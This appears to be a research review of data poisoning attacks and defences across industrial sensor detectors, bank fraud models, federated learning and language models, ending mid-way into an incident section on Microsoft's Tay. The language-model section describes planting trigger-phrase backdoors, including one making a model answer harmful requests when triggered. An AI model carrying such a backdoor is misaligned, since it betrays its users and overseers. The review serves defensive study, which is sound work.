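In 2020, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai applied gradual poisoning to neural networks that detect cyberattacks on industrial plants. Their *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* uses data from a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore, where engineers recorded 51 sensor readings and machine states every second during seven days of normal operation and four days of staged attacks. The researchers picked seven attacks in which someone falsifies a water-level sensor's readings so that the control system overfills or drains a tank.

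The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. It raises an alarm if the reconstruction error stays above a threshold throughout a short period, which prevents false alarms from brief spikes. The plant retrains it regularly on new readings that raised no alarm.

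The attacker controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. The attacker must send the same false readings to the control system and the detector. Before the sabotage, the attacker feeds in false cycles of the sensor's signal that drift toward the signal planned for the sabotage. Each false cycle must pass the current detector, and the retrained detector must still accept normal readings, because a burst of false alarms would reveal the attack.

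The researchers compared two ways of choosing the false cycles. The simple method takes the largest step it can toward the planned signal without raising an alarm. The elaborate one works backward through the training process to calculate which change would help the attacker most. The researchers tried both methods on all seven attacks, with detectors that examined 2, 10, 20 or 30 consecutive readings at a time. The simple method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations and the elaborate one in 20. A successful attack took between 1 and 39 poisoned sequences.

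Much of this success depended on a tolerant detector. The researchers scaled each sensor's normal range to a width of 1 and set the default threshold at 0.2, which allowed errors of up to a fifth of that range. At that setting, two of the attacks needed only one or two poisoned sequences, so the researchers retested them at 0.1. They found that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 on this dataset without causing false alarms. As they lowered it in steps for one attack, the attacker needed more poison and eventually could not succeed.

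A harder target can require more poisoned data than the detector was originally trained on. In tests on artificial wave signals, the elaborate method needed 12 to 85 poisoned sequences against every detector except the one that examined the shortest stretch of signal, when the false reading to be hidden differed from the true one by 90% of the normal range. That was 1.2 to 8.5 times as much data as the original training set, which was only as long as ten sequences. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai point out that an operator might notice such a long attack, and that natural changes in the plant could undo it.

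Examining more readings at a time also made the detector harder to poison, but slightly less accurate. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with 40. Running two detectors together, one examining 2 readings at a time and the other 22, protected better. In one test, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences to fool the first detector alone, 5 to fool the second alone, and 62 to fool both together.

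Unlike recorded data, a running plant can react to an attack. If a sensor falsely reports a low level, the control system opens a valve, the real level rises, and other readings change. Those changes could expose the poison or spoil its effect. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, therefore added a simulated chemical plant whose controls respond to the false readings. They report that the simulation showed how difficult it is to poison a system under active control. The results from recorded water data are thus better evidence that the detector is vulnerable than that a saboteur could exploit the weakness in a running plant.

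### Bank transfers

Paladini and colleagues designed an attack that poisons a bank's fraud detector. Each accepted fraud earns the thief money and also enters the training data as a legitimate transfer. The researchers simulated two months of attacks on thirty randomly chosen customers, using real transfers from an Italian bank and frauds that were mostly artificial. They ran each test three times and averaged the results.

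The attacks targeted six fraud detectors. Logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM) are comparatively simple models that add up weighted features. Random forest and XGBoost combine the outputs of many small decision trees. The remaining two were a neural network and an active learning system that paired the random forest with an autoencoder. Once a detector flagged a fraud against a customer, the bank froze the customer's account and the attacker could steal nothing more from it.

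The attackers followed a conservative, medium or greedy strategy, depending on how fast they raised the amounts. The table gives the total stolen under the greedy strategy when the bank retrained every two weeks.

| Detector | Black-box attacker | Gray-box attacker | White-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €62,549 | €60,338 | €279,612 |
| Random forest | €65,107 | €105,473 | €347,093 |
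| XGBoost | €264,530 | €190,480 | €468,046 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €310,000 | €488,120 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €371,697 | €871,092 |
| SVM | €349,876 | €304,903 | €1,029,231 |

The white-box attacker, who had an exact copy of the detector, was never caught. The black-box and gray-box attackers had to rely on their own imitation of the detector, which rejected about nine out of ten of the frauds they drafted. The bank's detectors accepted between 49% and 83% of the frauds these attackers then sent. Knowing the features and the retraining schedule gave the gray-box attacker no consistent advantage over the black-box one. The choice of detector mattered more, since the same black-box attack caused over five times as much loss with the SVM as with the random forest.

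In the black-box and gray-box tests, the attacker's accepted transfers made up only 0.011% to 0.024% of the total. If the total is the whole dataset of about 476,000 transfers, that is roughly 55 to 115 transfers spread over thirty victims.

It's hard to tell how much of the loss was due to poisoning. The totals include the first frauds against each victim, which were pure evasion because the model had not yet learned from any of the attacker's transfers. Later frauds could also get through because earlier ones had changed the victim's spending averages, even if the model stayed the same. The weekly growth in stolen money, which ranged from 21% to 128% in the black-box and gray-box tests, doesn't measure the effect of retraining, because the attacker's strategy called for larger sums over time anyway.

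Two other results suggest that the first attempt was especially important. In 34 of the 36 black-box and gray-box tests in which the bank retrained every two weeks, the median time to detection was under 14 days, so most of the detected frauds were caught before the first retraining. Paladini and colleagues also found little difference between weekly and fortnightly retraining, except for the neural network against a white-box attacker, where weekly retraining nearly doubled the loss. If poisoning had caused most of the losses, I would expect the retraining schedule to matter more often.

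The detectors in this experiment were also unusually sensitive. The researchers tuned them to catch over 90% of ordinary frauds, but this meant flagging between 4% and 9% of legitimate transfers. A bank that could not investigate so many alerts would have to choose a less sensitive setting, which would make the attacker's work easier. However, few criminals could obtain the bank data that the attack requires.

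As a countermeasure, the researchers altered some genuine transfers to look like a careful thief's, labelled them as fraud and added them to the training data. This almost completely stopped black-box and gray-box attacks on XGBoost. Against white-box attackers it cut the losses of most detectors by 18% to 84%, but the active learning system benefited less and sometimes did worse. The countermeasure also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector.

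### Data pooled from many devices

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stay on their owners' devices. A central server sends the current model to a selection of devices, such as phones. Each device trains the model briefly on its own data and sends back the resulting change in the parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and starts another round. Google uses this method to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri.

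The server never receives the data, so it can't check the data for poison. An attacker can put false data on a phone and let the normal software compute the update. An attacker who breaks into the software can send any update, which is called model poisoning. Model poisoning attacks can be very strong in the laboratory. One attack adds errors small enough to stay within the normal spread of legitimate updates. Others push the shared model in a harmful direction as far as the server's filter allows.

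*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that much of these attacks' strength comes from the test conditions. Earlier studies of attacks on overall accuracy typically simulated 50 to 100 participants, had all of them take part in every round, and gave the attacker control of 20% to 50% of them. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% would control 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.1% of participants a realistic upper limit for an attacker who only plants false data, and 0.01% for one who breaks into the software.

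They then designed attacks stronger than the existing ones and tested them under these limits, with thousands of simulated devices and only 25 to 50 of them taking part in each round. The table shows the shared model's accuracy when the server used a plain average, with no defence.

| Data | No attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
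| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning is highly robust in practice, and the results for false data support this conclusion. But the researchers also say that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a commercial service, and by that standard all three losses in the last column are serious.

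Simple defences on the server can limit the damage from poisoning. Norm bounding, for example, shrinks any update that exceeds a set size, so no single phone can move the model far. With robust averaging methods of this kind, even an attacker who controlled 1% of the devices reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most tests. Limiting how much data each phone may contribute also worked well against false data.

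The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% come from surveys and discussions with specialists and rest on an economic argument. To control 0.01% of Gboard's installations, an attacker would need 100,000 phones. At the researchers' estimate of about $25 per phone, the hardware alone would cost $2.5 million. Anyone with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. The argument is weaker for a government, or for a service on which an attacker can cheaply create fake participants. Some networks are designed in a way that makes this difficult. Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh (2022) point out in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks* that every smart meter in an electricity grid has to be physically registered with a utility.

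The study also covers only attacks on overall accuracy. A few devices that can't noticeably reduce a model's accuracy might still be able to plant a backdoor.

### Language models

Research on language models has reached a different conclusion about small shares of poisoned data. Developers train these models on text from the public web, which many people can edit. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Large models train on so much text that even this share would be an enormous amount, so they seemed safer.

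Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, and to behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and some variations in the amount of clean text.

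The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every model size tested. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over twenty times as much clean text. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the output became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale indicated noticeably damaged text, and every model poisoned with 250 or 500 documents exceeded 200 by the end of training.

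The researchers also tested whether the result held under other training conditions. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than on their share of the data, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on selected examples of good behaviour, when they taught a model to answer harmful requests if a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones required.

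The study is limited because its largest model is small by current standards and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the main training run would survive the safety training that developers normally do afterward.

### From a fixed collection to a live stream

The 250-document experiment used a fixed collection of text, but there are reasons to expect a similar result with a live stream. A model works through its training text in batches, which partly resembles learning from a stream. Souly and colleagues also found that the attacker needed more poisoned examples when many of them arrived in the same batch. They suspect that the attack works only after the model has taken a certain number of separate learning steps on poisoned data. If so, sending a few bad records at a time would not weaken the attack.

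When the researchers continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, although three test cases were too few to establish a rule. The effect of poison would fade similarly in a fraud detector that discounts or drops old data.

The most important difference may be the trigger. Ordinary documents don't contain the attacker's phrase, so adding clean text doesn't directly teach the model to ignore it. In a sensor or payment stream, genuine data about the same thing usually counteracts the poison. A plant's detector receives true water levels every day, and a bank's detector receives thousands of genuine transfers of similar size. More genuine data should then make the attack harder, as it does with the moving average. A backdoor in a stream, such as one triggered by a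 rare combination of payment amounts, would be closer to the language-model case.

The models also differ in capacity. A language model has hundreds of millions of parameters or more in which to store an unusual association. The fraud detectors of Paladini and colleagues used between 30 and 34 features, and some could learn few exceptions. Finally, someone who writes a web page controls every word of it, while a thief can set only a few fields of a bank transfer.

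### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

The experiments give very different answers, partly because they count different things.

| Study | Amount of poison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein and colleagues, network traffic | 10% extra traffic on one path for a week | Missed floods rose from 4% to 24% |
| Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, water plant | 1 to 39 false sequences from one sensor | The detector accepted a planned act of sabotage |
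| Paladini and colleagues, bank transfers | 0.011% to 0.024% of transfers | Thieves took €42,000 to €388,000 from thirty customers |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, federated learning | False data on 0.1% of devices | Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2 percentage points |
| Souly and colleagues, language models | 250 documents, at most 0.0035% of the text | A trigger phrase produced gibberish |

The attacker's goal explains part of the difference. To reduce a model's accuracy for everyone, attackers must outweigh honest data on every kind of input, and the federated experiments suggest that small groups do this badly. Changing the outcome for thirty customers or one trigger phrase takes much less poisoned data. The poisoned share also depends on the total it is measured against. The bank transfers were a negligible share of everything the bank processed, but a large share of the detector's data on each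 victim.

Findings also conflict on whether the share or the number of poisoned items determines success. In the moving average that Kloft and Laskov analysed, the share sets the limit, because each clean point pulls the average back. In the language-model experiments, the number determined success, and extra clean text hardly helped. These findings can both hold if success depends on how much clean data contradicts the poison. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly. A suitable test would poison the same stream twice, once in a region full of clean data and once in an empty one, and vary the amount of clean data each time.

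Unlike the other systems, the three detectors share the weakness of learning from whatever they fail to flag, so the poison they miss enters their training data. A stricter threshold at the plant kept out poison as well as sabotage, and a fraud detector that caught the first theft never learned from the later ones. Labels play a similar role in the malware experiment by Dolejš and colleagues, where correctly labelled samples did little harm.

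Operators therefore can't rely on a single percentage to judge how much poison is dangerous. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a thesis from Purdue University, instead estimates the smallest number of poisoned samples that an attacker would need against a particular detector. It does this for three common anomaly detection methods and compares the estimates with the numbers needed for real anomalies in standard test datasets.

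## Experiments on detecting and preventing poisoning

Operators of a system that learns from live data can reject a record before the model learns from it, limit how much one record changes the model, test a new model before releasing it, or restore an earlier model after an attack.

### Filtering out suspicious records

Data sanitization removes suspicious items before the model learns from them. The defender works out what normal data look like, scores each record by how unusual it is, discards the records with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five ways of computing the score for classifiers that sort items into two classes:

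- Distance to the centre. The filter averages the records in each class and measures how far each record lies from its class average.
- Slab. The filter draws a line between the two class averages and measures distance only along that line, which ignores features that don't separate the classes.
- Loss. The defender trains a first model on all the data and scores each record by how badly this model fits it.
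- Main directions. Like the PCA detector that Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned, the filter scores each record by the remainder that doesn't fit the main directions of the data.
- Nearest neighbours. The score is the distance to the fifth-nearest record.

None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters. The designers of those attacks had mostly ignored defences, so their poisoned records often looked extreme.

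### Attackers who plan around the filter

Koh and colleagues then designed attacks for an adaptive attacker. These attacks exploit the filter's need to learn what is normal from data that already contain the poison. A nearest-neighbour filter, for example, treats a record as normal if a few others lie close to it, even if the whole group is far from the clean data. Filters based on class averages are harder to fool this way, so the attack instead searches for the most damaging records that the filter will still accept.

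The defender discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, and the researchers judged each attack by how it did against the most effective filter. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam detector from 3% to 24%. For a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%. One of the attacks raised the error rate on pictures of dogs and fish from 1% to 8% but had almost no effect on handwritten ones and sevens. Steinhardt and other researchers had proved in 2017 that the distance and slab filters together protect a classifier trained on these digits against small amounts of poison.

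Two obvious remedies also failed. Discarding records that the trained model fits badly doesn't work, because an attacker can choose poisoned records that the resulting model fits well. Penalising large parameters more heavily reduces the influence of any single record, but it sometimes made the model more vulnerable. A heavily penalised model can't fit the few poisoned records closely, so they continue to influence its parameters.

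These attackers knew a lot, including the clean training data, the training procedure and the test data. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies a less informed attacker of regression models, which predict a number, such as how long a machine part will last. This attacker knows the model and its training data but not the defence. The attacker makes smaller changes to more records, which does less damage but is less likely to be detected.

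The attack got past the leading defences, and in some cases the defended model was less accurate than an undefended one. Most of these defences need an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, which operators rarely have. TRIM, for example, repeatedly trains on the records the model fits best and drops the rest. A method like this discards clean data if the estimate is too high and keeps poisoned data if it is too low. The 2026 results strengthen the 2018 finding, since an attacker can defeat a filter without knowing which one the defender uses.

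Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence called BayesClean. It fits a model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and uses this to decide how far a record may lie from its predicted value. The defender doesn't have to guess the amount of poison. BayesClean did better than earlier defences against stealthy attacks with many poisoned records. However, these attacks were a limited test because they were designed without knowledge of BayesClean, and older filters also looked strong until someone designed attacks to evade them.

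### When a filter allows rapid poisoning

The experiments by Koh and colleagues used fixed datasets. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri asked how quickly an attacker can take over a linear classifier that learns from a filtered data stream by online gradient descent (*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, 2019). The attacker knows the filter, can insert records anywhere in the stream, and tries to move the model to a particular set of parameters.

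In this kind of model, each record moves the parameters along the line of its own features, forward for one label and backward for the other. The attacker therefore needs records that point from the current parameters toward the target. If the filter accepts small records in every direction, the attacker can always find one. Wang and colleagues prove that the attacker then needs no more than about

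C log(λ/ε)

records, where λ is the size of the target parameters, ε is the distance from the target that the attacker will accept, and C is a constant that grows when the filter permits only small records. Because of the logarithm, getting ten times closer always costs the same number of extra records. The table shows when each defence allows such an attack and when it rules out reaching the target with any number of records.

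| Defence | Poisoning is rapid if | No attack can reach the target if |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit: reject records whose features are too large overall | Always | Never guaranteed |
| Trusted labelling: the attacker supplies the features, but someone else assigns the label | Small records that point toward the target get the label the attacker needs | No mixture of correctly labelled records points toward the target |
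| Distance to the class average | The accepted region for either class is wide enough to include a record of all zeros | The region is narrow and both classes push the model away from the target |
| Slab | The accepted slab for either class includes a record of all zeros | The slab is narrow and the target requires a move against the direction that separates the classes |

Wang and colleagues tested all of these except trusted labelling, for which they had no suitable labelling function. They used film reviews, breast tumour measurements, and two sets of images. The size limit was the weakest defence and the slab filter was the strongest. The slab filter could block the attack even with a threshold loose enough to accept 70% to 80% of the clean records.

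These tests measured only the final model. In a second set, the attacker had to cause errors throughout the stream, knew only the data that had already arrived, and supplied one record in ten at positions fixed beforehand. The results of this set depended heavily on how easy the task was to learn. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two invented tasks, both protected only by the size limit.

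In the easy task, each record has one feature, either +1 or −1, and the correct label is its sign. Every honest record therefore teaches the model the entire rule. If the attacker adds one poisoned record for every ten honest ones, the attack can make the model misclassify at most 10% of the honest records. In the hard task there are 10,000 features, and each honest record contains information about only one of them. With the same share of poison, the attacker can make the model misclassify at least half of the first million honest records, with a probability above 99%. The model forgets nothing in either task, but in the hard one it learns from honest records far more slowly than the attacker can mislead it.

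The real datasets followed this pattern. The tumour data, with nine features, had the lowest error rate under attack. The film reviews had the highest, and when the filters were weak, the attacker caused more errors than there were poisoned records. Thresholds that accepted 70% or 90% of the clean records usually worked best, because stricter ones removed too much of the data the model needed to learn from.

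Wang's results for the slab filter look much better than Koh's, but Wang and Koh both found the digits fairly easy to protect and the film reviews difficult. Wang's filters had the advantage of clean starting data that the attacker couldn't touch, and the streams contained at most 1,000 records, with no drift. A bank would need to renew its clean sample as its customers' habits changed.

### Limiting the influence of each record

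A defender can also keep suspicious records and reduce their effect. Clipping, which worked well as norm bounding in the federated-learning tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, does this during training. If a record would cause an update g longer than a limit L, the system shrinks it:

g → g × min(1, L/‖g‖)

Clipping shortens any model update longer than a limit L to length L, without changing its direction. If L is 1, an update of length 20 shrinks to a twentieth of its size. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists clipping among the standard methods of robust training, along with methods that reduce differences in the direction of updates. But a hundred updates of length L in the same direction can still move the model by 100L, so clipping alone offers little protection against gradual poisoning.

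Robust averaging uses measures such as the median, as ANTIDOTE did. If five sensors report 10, 11, 10, 12 and 90 degrees, their average is 26.6 but their median is 11. This works only while most values are genuine. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that industrial sites often buy their devices from a few suppliers, so an attacker who finds a weakness in one device can compromise many others with almost no extra effort.

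Adversarial training adds examples of the expected attack to the training data. *Online AutoML* copied each incoming batch, altered the copy as an attacker would, and trained on both versions. When the attacker had flipped every label, this raised the accuracy of one group of decision trees from 5.5% to 90.6%, but without any attack it cut the same model's accuracy from 93.6% to 11.2%. Both results probably occurred because the data had only two classes, so flipping a label corrected it if it was false and made it false if it was true.

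The undefended models are also a poor baseline. Several had an accuracy of 94.2%, and their other scores match those of a model that always gives the more common answer. The experiment therefore provides little support for adversarial training as a defence for live data.

### Telling poisoning from concept drift

A strict filter can block real changes in the data, but loosening it lets poisoned data through. Suppose our invented bank receives 100,000 payments in a week. Of these, 97,900 resemble earlier payments, 2,000 are genuine payments through a new service, and 100 are poisoned. The filter gives the last two groups similar scores because both are unusual.

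| | Strict filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payments rejected | 4,895 (5%) | 490 (0.5%) |
| Genuine new-service payments rejected | 1,600 (80%) | 400 (20%) |
| Poisoned payments rejected | 80 | 20 |
| Poisoned payments that reach the model | 20 | 80 |
| Poison as a share of all rejected payments | 1.2% | 2.2% |

Before the new service opened, the strict filter rejected 5% of honest payments. It now rejects 6.5% of them, and the model learns very little about the new service. Loosening the filter solves that problem but lets in four times as much poison. Investigating the rejected payments would help, but slowly. If the bank checked 200 of the strict filter's rejections at random, it would find two or three poisoned payments on average, with about a one-in-twelve chance of finding none.

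Drift also raises measured false-alarm rates. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) describes a detector that compares each member of a network with its neighbours. The researchers set the threshold to flag 5% of legitimate members and kept it there while they simulated drift affecting all members. False alarms rose to 6.1% in one dataset and 7.1% in another. When they added equally strong changes specific to each member, the rates were 6.2% and 13.2%. Comparing members with their neighbours therefore works better when one change affects everyone than when members change separately.

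Many systems that learn from streams use a drift detector, which raises an alarm when the model's errors or the data change enough to justify an update. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, gradual drift and drift that recurs, such as the weekly change in the use of public transport. Drift detectors don't identify the cause of a change. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes two ways to exploit this. An attacker can fake a drift, so that the system replaces a good model with one that has learned from poisoned data, or send contradictory data during a real drift to delay the system's response. If experts can label only a few records, the poisoned data may also use up their time.

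Korycki and Krawczyk tested both threats on 12 streams of one million to nearly ten million records each. In one set of tests, they randomly changed the labels of 5% to 25% of the records. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts, each a group of 250 artificial records with a consistent pattern. They paired the same type of classifier with each of five standard drift detectors, which triggered its updates.

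The classifier still performed acceptably with up to 10% of the labels changed, but at higher rates it often did little better than guessing. The false concepts did even more damage, and with enough of them the classifier did worse than random guessing, whichever standard detector was used. Yet 100 false concepts contain only 25,000 records, at most 2.5% of any of these streams. A small amount of poison with a consistent pattern was more harmful than a much larger number of random errors.

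Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent records. It tracks the average reconstruction error across small batches and signals drift when the trend changes in a way that earlier batches do not predict. To resist poisoning, it reduces the influence of extreme records when the network updates itself and switches off inputs that appear corrupted. The detector outperformed all five competitors on every stream, under both attacks. When the researchers tested the two protections separately, limiting extreme records helped more against changed labels, and switching off inputs helped more against false concepts.

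These results show that a detector can ignore some false drift and still follow real drift, but the attacks were not adaptive, meaning that the researchers generated the poison without using any knowledge of the detector. They also assume that real drift becomes more common as the stream continues, while attacks are occasional and make up a small part of the data. A patient attacker could violate this assumption by increasing the poison slowly. Hu and Duan's 2026 proof establishes a limit on detection, at least for the learning methods they study, because a persistent attack can be statistically identical to a real change. The defender then needs outside evidence, such as a phone call to a customer or an engineer's inspection of a sensor.

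A drift alarm alone is little help in identifying its cause. In *Online AutoML*, a drift detector raised 13 alarms for one decision tree without any poison and 13 again when 40% of the labels were false. In another test, only one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned record. Counting such matches is a harsh measure, since a drift alarm follows a build-up of errors and needn't occur at the record that caused them. The first comparison is more informative, though it comes from a single dataset and a model that apparently always gave the same answer.

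Drift detection can even bring poisoned samples into the training data. Some antivirus systems select the most unusual new programs for experts to inspect and then retrain on them. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, simulated an attacker who submits harmless programs containing a hidden trigger. The experts correctly label them as harmless, and the classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. In one test on Android programs, disguised malware fooled the classifier about 72% of the time without poisoning and about 87% after 4,000 poisoned samples had entered the training set. Correct labels did not stop this backdoor, although they had largely protected the detector of Dolejš and colleagues.

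The attacker also had to avoid the drift detector, so that no expert would examine the malware. Adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. Some detectors learned to place programs with the trigger further from ordinary harmless software, which made those programs look more unusual. The number of poisoned samples is therefore an unreliable measure of an attack's strength when a system has several learning components. The test favored the attacker in one respect, because every sample added during retraining was poisoned.

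### Using the age of the data

Most defences tolerate only a limited number of poisoned records, but an attacker who can post online or create fake accounts may be able to add as many as they like. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead sets limits on an attack's earliness and duration. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is the time between its first and last poisoned records. The main assumption is that attackers cannot falsify the date on which a record became available.

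The defence, temporal aggregation, trains a separate model on each period's data and takes a vote among the most recent models. Suppose a system keeps 24 monthly models, and 17 classify an item correctly while 7 choose the same wrong answer. An attack that lasts four months can corrupt at most four models, however many records the attacker adds. In the worst case, four correct votes switch to the wrong answer, and the correct answer still wins 13 to 11. A five-month attack could produce a 12–12 tie.

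The guarantee weakens if the training periods overlap. If each model learns from the latest three months, every month of data affects three models, and a four-month attack can affect six. The correct answer could then lose the vote 11 to 13. In general, an attack lasting τ periods can affect up to τ + n − 1 models if each model learns from n periods.

Wang and Feizi applied the method to sorting news headlines into 41 categories, using nearly 192,000 headlines published over 71 months. They used the last 35 months for testing. An ordinary model trained on the latest month was right 54% of the time. A vote among 24 monthly models was only slightly less accurate, and a sizeable share of its answers was provably safe from attacks that had started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Because these guarantees are calculated, they also hold against adaptive attackers,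 as long as the assumption about dates is true.

Drift reduces the method's accuracy more on some subjects than on others. When Wang and Feizi trained a single model on the latest twelve months of data instead of the latest month, its accuracy fell from 59% to 26% on world news but rose from 52% to 62% on travel. Old models are likely to vote badly on subjects that change quickly.

Temporal aggregation is suited to defending against an attack that must end soon, for instance because an intruder expects to lose access. It offers no guarantee against a fraudster who sends a few bad payments every month for two years, since all 24 models could then be corrupt. An intruder who edits old stored records also defeats it, because the poison then appears to come from months before the attack. The operator has to protect the stored records as well as their dates.

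### Testing a new model and restoring an old one

Before releasing a retrained model, an operator can compare it with the current one on a trusted test set of records with carefully checked labels, kept out of the training data. The operator compares the two models' errors overall and for important groups, and releases the new one only if it is not worse by more than a set margin. This should catch an attack that makes the model much worse in general.

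The check may miss other attacks if they do their damage gradually. If the bank tolerates a fall of half a percentage point at each weekly release, twenty releases in a row could pass while the total fall reached ten points. Comparing each candidate with an older, fixed model as well would reveal the total decline, though some of it could come from ordinary drift.

Targeted attacks are harder to catch with a random test set. If every customer made the same number of payments, a random test set of 10,000 payments from the bank that Paladini and colleagues studied would include about five from the thirty victims' accounts. Probably none of those five would resemble the thief's next transfer. A backdoor will not show up in testing unless the test set happens to contain its trigger.

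Hu and Duan's defence compares models without a test set. It measures how much the parameters change at each update, since poisoned data can cause an unusually large change. But a large change can also occur when clean data repair a model that an earlier attack damaged, so Hu and Duan compare the last two updates in a way that removes the effect of everything before them. If the result is suspicious, the system rejects the new data and keeps the old model. In their experiments on real datasets, this method outperformed existing ones. Their guarantee that the model converges holds only if the attacker eventually stops.

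If poisoned data gets through, the operator can roll back to an earlier model. This requires a saved copy of each model and a list of the data it learned from. The operator estimates when the attack began, restores the last model from before that date, removes the suspect records and retrains on the rest. Restoring the model alone isn't enough, because the next training run would use the same poisoned records.

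Late labels make it hard to establish when poisoning began. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that poisoned data can enter retraining before anyone detects them, and that the evidence of the damage lies in the labels that operators normally trust. A bank that retrains weekly and discovers a fraud after 30 days may have released four affected models. Rolling back further is safer but discards a month of genuine learning about customers. Wang and Feizi suggest that rolling models back quickly could complement their time-based defence. The attacker would need a long campaign to change the vote, and would lose the benefit soon after.

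### Cross-checks, signatures and provenance

In a physical system, the operator can check each sensor against others or against a physical law. Suppose a tank has a floor area of two square metres, and meters show 1.2 cubic metres of water flowing in each hour and 0.2 flowing out. The level should rise by 0.5 metres an hour. If the level sensor shows a rise of only 0.1 metres, at least one reading is wrong, and the operator can keep all three readings out of the training data until someone finds the fault.

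To falsify the level undetected, an attacker must also control the flow meters or stay within the check's tolerance. The check needs some tolerance because no meter is exact. If it allows a mismatch of one centimetre an hour, a false reading can drift by 24 centimetres in a day. Comparing the day's total flow with the day's change in level would make this drift easier to see, but small meter errors would add up too. A second level sensor would help more, if the same attacker can't compromise both.

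Digital signatures protect data on the way from the sensor to the model. The device uses a secret key to compute a signature from the reading, the time and a serial number, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key. If anyone has changed a digit, the check fails. A repeated or missing serial number shows that someone has resent or removed a reading. Signatures can stop an intruder on the network from altering records, and they make backdating harder, which helps to satisfy the main assumption of Wang and Feizi.

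But a device that hasn't been tampered with can still sign a false reading. If someone holds a lighter to a thermometer, the thermometer will produce a valid signature for the temperature it measures. If a thief takes over a customer's phone and orders a transfer, the phone will produce a valid signature for the order. An attacker who steals the secret key can sign anything. Signatures on incoming records also don't protect against labelling mistakes.

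Provenance extends the check to the rest of the pipeline by recording where each item came from, who or what changed it, and which models learned from it. An accurate record of a reading's history doesn't show that the reading was true. Provenance is mainly useful after engineers discover tampering. If they find that someone tampered with a sensor in March, they can look up every later training run that used its readings, remove those readings and choose a model from before March to restore.

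## Incidents, field measurements and surveys

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contains very few real cases of data poisoning. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, separates incidents from exercises, in which researchers attack a system to test it. By July 2026, the catalogue's case numbers ran from 0 to 67. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, an index based on a May 2026 copy of the catalogue, lists three poisoning cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, a batch of altered ransomware on the service VirusTotal, and an exercise on web datasets. Neither incident involved sensors, payments or industrial equipment. In both, the public evidence that a model learned from the bad data is weaker than the catalogue implies.

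### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. The company had designed it to talk like a 19-year-old American and to adapt to the people it talked to. Within hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch.

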